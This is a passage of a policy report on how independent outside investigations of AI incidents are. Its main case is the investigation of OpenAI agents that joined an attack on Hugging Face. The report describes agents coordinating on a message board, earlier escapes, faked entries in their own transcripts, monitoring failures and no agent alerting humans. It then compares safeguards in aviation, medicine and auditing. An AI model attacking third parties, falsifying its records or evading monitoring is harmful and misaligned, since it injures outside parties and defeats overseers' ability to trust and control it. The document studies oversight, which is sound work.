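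A smaller redaction concerns the investigators' estimate of how much agent activity they had missed. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity. One calculation suggested that resets had erased activity from 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. The investigators believed the true figure was 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons and part of the method. Readers can't check the lower figure, but they can compare it with the test on 100 random messages, which the investigators describe in full and which gave a consistent result.

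The investigators also left out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This protects third parties, and readers lose little by it.

Nobody outside can tell whether the unexplained redactions were necessary, and readers have only the redaction summary statement to rely on.

### Changes to emphasis and tone

OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions. Wijk and colleagues write that in response they made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." They give no examples, and the earlier drafts remain private, so readers can't compare versions as they could with METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

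Some of these changes must have been improvements, because the incident was extremely complicated and OpenAI's staff knew their own systems better than three visitors did. The investigators kept revising their understanding as they received more data, and they describe several mistakes by their AI helpers that took them some time to catch. Readers benefit when a company corrects such mistakes before publication.

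Changes to emphasis are harder to judge because each can be small and leave every fact in place. For example, the investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human to what was happening, and they discuss this about 60 pages into a 91-page report. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced where this finding appears, and the authors may always have planned to put it there. But readers have no way to check whether an earlier draft opened with it.

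The investigators also disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

Their concern was reasonable. Nothing obliged OpenAI to let anyone in, and a company that gets a damaging report from investigators it invited may decide next time to publish only its own account. But any effect the concern had on the text would have favoured the company, without OpenAI having to ask for anything. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs an evaluation organisation, made a similar point about evaluators in general. She told Reuters in October that they have very privileged access and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it comes at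 a cost.

In October OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This matches how it treated the Hugging Face report. The statement doesn't cover the feedback on emphasis and tone, which requires no right to redact.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI had been reading the outside investigators' drafts since the start of August, and its own report drew partly on their work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI could therefore write its report knowing what the investigators would publish, but they could not respond to it in theirs.

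OpenAI's report argues that the safeguards it uses for public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim particularly needed an outside check because it suggests that the public versions are better protected, but the investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. They thought it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had not tested this.

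OpenAI (2026) wrote in an accompanying post that it had worked closely with external advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. The advisers may have checked much that METR and Redwood could not. But they were helping OpenAI validate its own account, which is a different job from investigating the incident and publishing a separate one.

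Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the specific instructions the company had given the agents and included no code or actual messages between agents. The outside investigators summarised the instructions and printed many of the messages. Even after the redactions, their report gave the public considerably more evidence about the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's did.

### Was it an independent investigation?

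A few days after publication, Kahn listed the main complaints. Commentators asked why the investigators had only six days on the premises, why they could not use the model behind most of the attack, and why about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the logs. They also asked why OpenAI had excluded both the agents' earlier escapes and the events after the company discovered the attack. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation of a crash in this way.

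It is unclear whether OpenAI was at fault for the missing logs. The investigators attributed part of the gap to resets of the agents' environments, and they also found transcripts that ended early for unknown reasons. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had not preserved the logs, which suggests more carelessness than these findings establish.

The complaint about the model is stronger. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just led an attack on another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could run new experiments on it, for instance to see whether it would have done something worse under different conditions.

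Other critics rejected the word "independent", arguing that the investigators could not have written freely because OpenAI could redact the text, withhold data and free usage, and decline to invite anyone next time. One critic thought the investigators should have pulled out publicly once they realised that the agents had begun cooperating outside the period they were studying.

A public withdrawal might have embarrassed OpenAI into widening the scope. It might also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and without the evidence that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. The investigators found that evidence on their third and last visit. They could not have known in early August that they would find it, so they took a risk by staying, and it happened to turn out well.

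Wijk and colleagues responded to doubts about influence by writing that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions despite the trade-offs they had described. They called OpenAI very forthcoming and said the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. METR has a stake in such praise because it wants companies to issue more invitations, but specific facts support it, including more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, conversations with nine researchers and two extra visits.

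The published text supports them on the main findings. OpenAI let them publish that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack on another company, that some had faked their records, and that most of the agents' reasoning about the attack had shown little ethical restraint. It also let them publish the terms, the redactions and their own worries about deterring other companies. If OpenAI had used its powers mainly to protect its image, it would have had obvious reasons to contest these passages.

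But all the main findings concern what the agents did. The questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI's managers most, such as why its monitoring failed and whether its response was adequate, were out of scope from the beginning. So OpenAI's willingness to publish bad news about its models is weak evidence that it would have accepted criticism of its own decisions.

The report's analysis and conclusions can fairly be called independent, since the investigators took no payment, did their own research and vouch for the result. OpenAI largely controlled the scope, so the term fits that poorly. The wording falls somewhere in between, and outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI changed it without seeing the drafts. Readers can reasonably trust the facts about 7 to 13 July while giving less weight to their order, tone and prominence.

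After six days on the premises and six drafts, the investigators also could not explain why the attack lost momentum. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators thought something outside the agents had probably shut them down, and Kahn reported that OpenAI may have ended the tests without realising what the agents were doing. OpenAI's operating records would probably settle the question.

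## How do aviation, medicine and financial auditing protect an investigator's report?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents such as train derailments and airliner crashes, doesn't need a company's agreement to collect evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators can enter the accident site, copy relevant records of any date and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted AI companies to face the same kind of scrutiny.

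Medicine and financial auditing depend less on such powers. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and listed companies pay their own auditors, so the rules mostly limit what the paying company can do to the result.

### Companies as parties to an accident investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, so it brings in airlines, manufacturers and other organisations as "parties" that supply technical help. A party must be an organisation whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air travel, is automatically a party to aviation cases, but no company has a right to take part. In AI evaluation, by contrast, the company decides whether to let evaluators in.

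Section 831.11 of the regulations bars anyone in a legal position, and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, from acting as a party's representative. Where practicable, the company must also send someone who was not directly involved in the accident. Each representative signs an NTSB form certifying that they are participating to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. A witness may bring a lawyer to an interview, but the lawyer may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer.

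This rule would have prevented some of the problems that data-breach investigators described to Schwarcz and colleagues, such as lawyers arguing for days over whether a server was vulnerable. A representative could still consult the company's lawyers after hours.

The parties to an NTSB investigation work in groups, each led by an investigator who writes a factual report that the parties check for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may propose their own findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, but the NTSB puts these proposals in a public file. The Board's members then debate the final report at a public meeting, where the parties may not speak to them. A manufacturer that wants the Board to blame the pilots therefore has to make its case where anyone can read it. By contrast, OpenAI's suggestions about the structure, emphasis and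 tone of the Hugging Face report are still private.

The NTSB also makes the final decision on whether to disclose confidential information. A company marks the pages it considers confidential, and the Board must let it comment and give it at least ten days' notice before disclosing them. But the Board can publish commercial secrets when it needs them to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of probable cause. A party that reviews its own conduct after an accident must give the NTSB its findings. If they include legally privileged material, the NTSB decides whether the investigation requires making it public. Anthropic, by contrast, kept privileged material away from the METR staff working inside the company.

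Parties to an NTSB investigation can't publish their own version of events while it is under way. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 after it left Portland, Oregon. That June a senior Boeing executive told reporters about possible causes without the NTSB's permission. The NTSB wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of the information was inaccurate or new to its investigators (NTSB, 2024). Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the NTSB was producing and could not question witnesses at the hearing in August. OpenAI was under no such restriction when it published its own account of the Hugging Face attack.

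### Pressure on the Board

The party system gives companies early knowledge of an investigation, which they can misuse. *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the US research institute RAND, concluded that the system works well in most circumstances despite "inherent conflicts of interest".

The best-known recent example of alleged interference involves the railway company Norfolk Southern. One of its freight trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion blew open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the chemical. The NTSB found that the decision was flawed because the evidence showed the cars were cooling. Funk, Krisher and Orsagos (2024) reported in *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern tried to interfere with derailment probe* that the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, accused the railway of delaying or withholding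 information and of trying to shape the conclusions. She said she had to threaten subpoenas twice. A contractor had told investigators that it kept no record of the cars' temperatures, and they needed about two months to obtain texts and emails showing that it had.

Homendy also said that an executive threatened in a private meeting that the company would defend its decision in the media and at hearings. Norfolk Southern replied that it had cooperated fully and ethically. The Board published its criticism anyway. The railway could slow the investigation and argue with the investigators, but it could not redact or block the report. The threat of a subpoena probably mattered more than any fine, since the maximum civil penalty in the 2022 regulations was $1,850 per violation.

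Another weakness is that likely defendants take part in investigations while victims may not, as Green and Pounian note in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. A federal appeals court had ruled in *Joshi v. NTSB* that courts can't review the Board's findings of probable cause. Green and Pounian's firm represents crash victims, so it has an interest in this argument, but the imbalance is real. An AI evaluation has a similar imbalance if the evaluator hears only from the developer.

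### The bar on using reports in damages suits

Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report may be admitted as evidence or used in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. A crash victim's lawyer can't show jurors the NTSB's finding that a faulty valve caused the crash. The lawyer has to prove the cause from other evidence, such as maintenance records and expert testimony.

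The bar on using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits covers the Board's determinations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the Board's accident report separately from the factual accident report that investigators prepare, and the form that parties sign acknowledges that facts from the investigation may later be used in litigation. Lawyers still disagree about which material the bar covers. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, in which a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The side defending the evidence had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

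A company has less reason to soften a report that nobody can use against it in a damages suit. Barring that use addresses the fear that led breach lawyers to ask for reports without adjectives, or for no report at all. But a company may still worry about investors, regulators and customers, who can read the report even if jurors can't. Norfolk Southern had already announced a $600 million settlement with residents when Homendy accused it of interference, and it still cared how the Board described its decision.

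The bar also denies victims the use of what may be the best available analysis of the accident. In aviation they get a thorough public investigation in return, by an agency the company doesn't control. They would get less in return if AI safety reports had the same protection while the developer still chose the scope and redacted the text. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for data breaches separates analysis from facts much as the NTSB's rule does.

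### Comments that the investigators reject

A crash often involves several countries, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets common rules in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The country running the investigation sends a draft of its final report to the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. ICAO's training slides, *Consultation on the draft final report*, explain how an earlier edition of the annex handles their comments. The investigators must either amend the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the country that made it wishes, append the comment to the published report. The appendix is only for specific technical points on which the two sides couldn't agree, so a country can't use it for complaints about wording. Airlines and manufacturers can submit comments through their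 governments.

The earlier edition of Annex 13 allowed 60 days for comments. The current one allows 30, and a country can ask for up to 60, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

Publishing the subject's objections alongside the report lets readers compare the two positions, so the subject can dispute an investigator's mistakes without being able to overrule the investigator. It also gives the subject a reason to comment carefully, because a weak objection will be public under the subject's name.

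Investigators can leave another agency's objections out of their final report, as happened in Ethiopia's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX crash of March 2019. The NTSB took part because Boeing is American, and it thought the draft said too little about human factors, meaning the role of people's performance in the accident. It sent comments, found the revised draft still inadequate, and sent longer comments. The Ethiopian investigators neither adopted the longer comments nor appended them to the final report, which only linked to an outdated version. The NTSB could not compel them to include its comments, so it published them on its own website (NTSB, 2022). It also noticed that the final report differed significantly from the last draft it had seen.

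Some investigations never produce a final report. Of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% led to a published report, according to airline association data cited by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes to Annex 13 after some governments had ended investigations early or transferred them to other bodies. The new text clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. It also suggests, but does not require, that a country with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another country or invite observers. The changes take effect in November 2028.

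### Medical journals and the sponsors of trials

A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial usually writes the protocol, which sets out how researchers will run the trial. Doctors at hospitals and universities then treat the patients, and their contracts may limit what they can publish.

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish studies done under terms that give a sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. Its current recommendations tell authors to avoid agreements that restrict their access to the data or their freedom to analyse it and publish when and where they choose. Authors must also describe the sponsor's role in the study.

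A sponsor can still read the manuscript. Contracts commonly give it 30 to 60 days to point out errors, apply for patents and ask the authors to remove confidential information. After that, the researchers are free to publish. Without a deadline, the company could delay its comments indefinitely, which would give it something close to an approval right.

A sponsor that reports results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, has to disclose any agreement restricting what the lead researcher may publish, unless the researcher is its employee. One of the standard answers is that the sponsor can review a publication and delay it for up to 60 days but can't require changes. No comparable public register exists for AI evaluations.

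The evidence on whether trial contracts have improved is discouraging. In a 2006 *JAMA* paper, Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 protocols for industry trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. They found publication restrictions in 91% of them and no mention of these restrictions in any of the resulting articles. A larger 2016 study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, found that 86% of industry protocols gave the sponsor the right to disapprove or at least review publications. Authors mentioned such agreements in about a quarter of the articles.

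In 2021, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* compared 42 protocols with the documents that patients read before agreeing to take part:

| | Fully paid for by industry | Partly paid for by industry |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols examined | 32 | 10 |
| Protocols that restricted publication | 29 (91%) | 1 (10%) |

None of the patient documents for the 30 trials with restrictions mentioned the restrictions. The sponsor owned all the data in 19 of the 32 trials paid for entirely by industry, and the investigators owned the data in none of them.

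These figures suggest that authors became more open about restrictions while the restrictions hardly changed. But the studies used different samples, and a "restriction" can mean anything from a short review to a veto. A sponsor that reviews a manuscript for 30 days and then can't stop the researchers from publishing it may be doing nothing wrong, so the 91% figures alone don't show how many sponsors could suppress a result.

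The editors' rule is weak partly because editors see an article only after the trial has ended. They may never see the contract, and they can't refuse an article that nobody submits. Universities can intervene earlier because they sign the contracts. In a 2004 survey described in the 2016 study, about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. A sponsor that wanted that control could look for a school among the other 15%.

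Since 2005 the editors have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, so if the results never appear, anyone can see that the trial took place and ask what happened. In the invented example of ten AI companies, a register listing all ten at the start would have shown that two had dropped out.

Evaluators could set up such a register themselves, listing each evaluation's questions, planned completion date and publication terms. To avoid revealing an unreleased model, the register could identify it by an arbitrary code, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for model versions, and add the company's name later. That would keep the model secret for a while and still leave a record of the evaluation.

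AI evaluators would find it harder to copy the journals' refusal to publish. Drug companies need doctors to read about their products in respected journals, so the editors have something valuable to withhold. AI companies can usually launch a model without an outside evaluation, so evaluators who jointly refused bad terms might get less work.

### Auditors and the clients who pay them

A listed company writes its own financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report.

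Section 303 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes it illegal for a company's officers or directors to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor to make the financial statements materially misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, implements the ban through Rule 13b2-2, which also covers people acting under the direction of officers or directors. These can include the company's lawyers. An attempt can break the rule even if it fails, as long as the person should have known that it could make the statements misleading if it succeeded. The SEC's examples of improper influence include offering the auditor future work, threatening to cancel the audit and supplying misleading legal analysis.

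The ban allows ordinary disagreement. A finance director may tell the auditor that a number is wrong and explain why, but may not threaten to hire another firm if the auditor disagrees. A similar rule for AI would let a developer correct an evaluator's count of misbehaving runs but forbid it to threaten to withhold access to the next model. This rule would be harder to enforce, because accounting has detailed standards for judging whether a statement is misleading and AI safety has few that everyone accepts. A developer could say that it only wanted a fairer emphasis, and a regulator might struggle to prove otherwise.

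The act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives whose numbers are being checked, to appoint, pay and oversee the audit firm. The lead audit partner must step aside after five years, but in the United States the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.

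When a US listed company changes auditors, it must announce the change within four business days. It must also disclose whether it disagreed with the departing auditor about accounting matters in the two most recent financial years, and ask that auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the disclosure. An AI company that stops working with an evaluator has no such duty.

Companies still pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 helped bring about the act, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. The act now bars audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but the audit fee itself is valuable enough to make a firm want to keep the client, even when the partner rotates. Brundage and colleagues want researchers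 to look urgently for ways of paying AI auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that the act created to inspect accounting firms.

METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but its need for access creates a similar conflict of interest. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so a company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, but a developer that dismisses an evaluator doesn't have to replace it until AI laws require outside audits.

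### What evaluators could obtain by contract

A developer could agree to many of these protections in an evaluator's terms of engagement, without any new law. Others depend on a power that neither the developer nor the evaluator has.

| Protection | Can a contract supply it? |
|---|---|
| Company experts check facts and stay out of the analysis | Yes |
| Company lawyers don't take part in the fact-finding | Yes |
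| Company objections appear beside the report | Yes |
| The company's review ends after a fixed period | Yes |
| Public registration before the work starts | Yes, if the company allows the evaluator to name it or use a code |
| A new lead evaluator every few years | Yes, though few people have the expertise |
| A public statement when an evaluator and a company part ways | Yes |
| The investigator decides whether to publish a secret | In principle, but the company would be giving up its main safeguard |
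| No threats or retaliation against the evaluator | Partly, since a contract can forbid threats but can't easily oblige the company to hire the evaluator again |
| Subpoenas and entry to premises | No |
| A bar on using the report in damages suits | No, because a contract can't bind the people who sue |

Separating facts from analysis would probably help most for the least effort. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's staff could have checked the dates, counts and descriptions of its systems without seeing the investigators' conclusions or the order in which they appeared. OpenAI could still have corrected factual errors. The separation would have been imperfect, because the choice of facts also shapes a report and OpenAI would still have wanted to check the conclusions for confidential information. The investigators could have shown it the conclusions later, for redaction only, and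 published any comments on emphasis alongside the report.

A contractual right of access is weaker than a subpoena, even when the contract is broadly worded. If a company hands over only a third of the relevant records, as OpenAI at first did without realising it, an evaluator can complain, publish a warning or leave, while the NTSB can go to court to enforce a subpoena. An evaluator could sue for breach of contract, but a small nonprofit that depends on companies' invitations would rarely want to.

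Terms can also change from one contract to the next. OpenAI could not block METR's Frontier Risk Report, but it could block METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

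## What independence terms do evaluators and AI companies now propose?

Companies and evaluators mostly settled their terms in private until the autumn of 2026, when they began to argue about them in public after the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise that Anthropic and OpenAI soon had to write into contracts.

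### Promises in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading developer give a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic would start at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Anthropic, unlike those banks, chooses who examines it.

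The phrase "without editorial control" leaves open what a company may redact. Amodei went on to write that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not black out findings only because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he would let the company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party.

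The word "only" matters because a company can have more than one reason to remove a finding. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's models now do most of the work of designing their successors. The finding is unfavourable because it suggests that the company's staff may lose track of what they are building, and it is commercially sensitive because rivals would want to know it. The company could remove the finding and truthfully say that embarrassment was not the only reason.

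OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Reuters reported that in OpenAI's version, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should decide the findings, while developers could still protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope beforehand can give a company a large say in what is evaluated, even if the evaluator has complete control over the findings. The Hugging Face investigation came to exclude OpenAI's safeguards and response through such an agreement.

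On 29 September President Trump presented the heads of the leading AI companies with a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed it. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could hire a firm of its choice, call it independent, set the questions and approve the report without breaking the pledge.

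### The evaluators' letter

That same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Reuters summarised the conditions as independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation.

Amodei and OpenAI had already offered something close to independent control of findings, so the disagreement is about what counts as control. An evaluator who can write any conclusion but must delete the evidence for it still controls the finding in a narrow sense.

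Broad access matters because an evaluator can only report what it has seen. The investigators at OpenAI controlled their own analysis throughout, but they did not find the faked entries until they had fuller data.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest of the three to put into a contract. Suing an evaluator is easy to recognise as retaliation, but a company that chooses a different evaluator the next year may have ordinary reasons for doing so.

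The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and published minimum conditions for them. Drawing on these conditions, Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and receive no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

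### The October negotiations

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

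Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately characterise all of the company's discussions. Anthropic had told evaluators it had worked with before that they would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

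OpenAI's denial does not rule out approval rights over part of a report. Reuters had also seen a contract, of a kind AI labs already use with some evaluators, that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's published excerpts do, this clause in effect gives the company approval rights over the report.

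Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators makes more sense for some powers over a report than for others. A new evaluator may misunderstand Anthropic's systems, so the company has good reason to see a draft and comment on it. The evaluator may also be careless with secrets, which is a good reason for strict security and a right to redact. Neither problem requires a right to approve the whole report, including the parts that are accurate and contain no secrets.

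### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR, which had put six employees inside the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. These include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

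Other evaluators get less. Reuters described a system with three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped questions | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

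METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

That offer could give SecureBio a reason to soften its review, because Anthropic must approve the review and will then decide whether SecureBio can write a later one without approval. A harsh review might well impress Anthropic's safety staff, but SecureBio can't know that in advance, and readers of a mild review can't tell whether SecureBio was being careful or hoping to win that permission. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by setting the conditions for permission beforehand, such as keeping certain information confidential for three months, and not basing the decision on what the first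 review says.

METR's terms look much better on paper, but most of the strongest evidence in its report on research speed at Anthropic, published three weeks later, was redacted. METR had begun the work in August, so an older agreement may have governed it. Or the "narrow" categories may be wide enough to cover most of what METR found persuasive. The companies' public statements don't settle which explanation is right, and METR's next report under the October terms should be a better test.

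The six embedded METR evaluators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It has encouraged staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

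METR had published its own proposal a day before the announcement. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The list is shorter than the letter's, and most of it would be easy for a company to accept. Private interviews would be harder, because a company can't correct a statement it didn't hear.

OpenAI named its own outside assessors in November, on the terms Mother Jones criticised. In December thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the labs for letting evaluators in but concluded that they were not providing the full access they had promised. He blamed intellectual property more than bad faith, since even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has trade secrets, and protecting them makes the arrangement expensive and annoying.

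### Editorial control and time to comment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, have written the most detailed terms for embedded assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, covers audits of a whole company and is less specific about contracts. The two groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate.

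Evaluators and AI companies both want evaluators to decide their own conclusions and companies to have a chance to correct facts. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer should have only a narrow right to redact, and that the evaluator should state whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, they can publish the disagreement next to the findings, much as countries do with accident reports. The developer should also publish a response that lists the recommendations it will adopt, gives a timetable, and explains why it rejected the others.

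Charnock and colleagues want to limit the developer's time for comments but do not suggest a number of days. METR gave four companies one week to review its Frontier Risk Report, and drug companies commonly get 30 to 60 days. Charnock and colleagues also want a detailed public report at least every quarter. With a 60-day review, two thirds of the quarter would pass before the public saw each report, and the company's models might have changed by then. One or two weeks seems more realistic for corrections if the company's experts have been answering factual questions all along.

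Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This is better than the silent withdrawal that METR allowed in its pilot, because the public would at least know which developer had withdrawn. But the developer could still suppress the findings, and the paper ends by recommending a guarantee that developers can't block them.

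Charnock and colleagues also suggest that if a company ignores a serious finding, the evaluator should report it first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. This helps with findings that are too sensitive to publish, such as a hole in the company's defences that an attacker could use tomorrow. Writing to the board may then be better than threatening to publish. This works only if the board is willing to overrule the managers, and Charnock and colleagues accept that escalation to government may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

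### Who pays

METR takes no fees, which works for a nonprofit with donors, but donations won't easily pay for permanent teams inside five or six companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the field needs a viable business model and that nobody has settled who pays.

A ban on payments that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive, such as a bonus if the model passes, but a company can still pay every evaluator the same flat fee and rehire the ones it liked. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who will accept easier ones. Standard terms stop evaluators from competing by giving up publication rights. Evaluators could still compete by judging leniently, which is hard to detect through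 a contract.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The article argues that philanthropy, which has filled the gap so far, is too small and unpredictable to support the field. A company that disliked its report could not punish the evaluator by withholding the fee, because the contributing developers would pay it jointly.

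The fund's weak point is who would run it. The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene its founding members to provide the first money. Those companies compete, but they share an interest in assessments that are cheap, quick and not too alarming. Evaluators might therefore have to please the developers as a group instead of a single one. Fixed contributions and a board with no company members would reduce this risk. A fund would not help with access, which each company would still grant or refuse by itself.

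### Conflicts of interest

People who know enough to evaluate an advanced model have often worked for a company that builds one. METR's founder came from OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined METR in 2025. Banning any past connection would exclude much of the available talent, and Charnock and colleagues call such a ban impractical and undesirable. They prefer disclosure and point to US audit firms, which must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards.

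The prospect of a future job at an AI company probably threatens an evaluator's independence more than a past job there. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, and a disclosure form won't show that. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Certain senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions, which would also prevent a company's employees from auditing it soon after they leave.

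These rules make evaluation less attractive as a career, and AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits. A one-year wait may be a minor burden for a bank examiner with a secure government job, but it might deter a 28-year-old researcher in a fast-moving field from ever becoming an evaluator.

Evaluators who work beside the same employees for months may also start to adopt their views. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff or, where there are too few people to rotate, having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. Anthropic's secrecy rules make outside review harder because METR staff who aren't on the embedded team can't see its work. They may have to judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

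Anthropic's rule that evaluators must not depend on it financially must be applied carefully to firms owned by larger businesses. In September the company said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and that it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. An evaluator with a large parent can afford to lose one contract. But its parent may have commercial ties to a developer even if the evaluator has none, so a disclosure rule should cover the whole group.

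### Legal protection and retaliation

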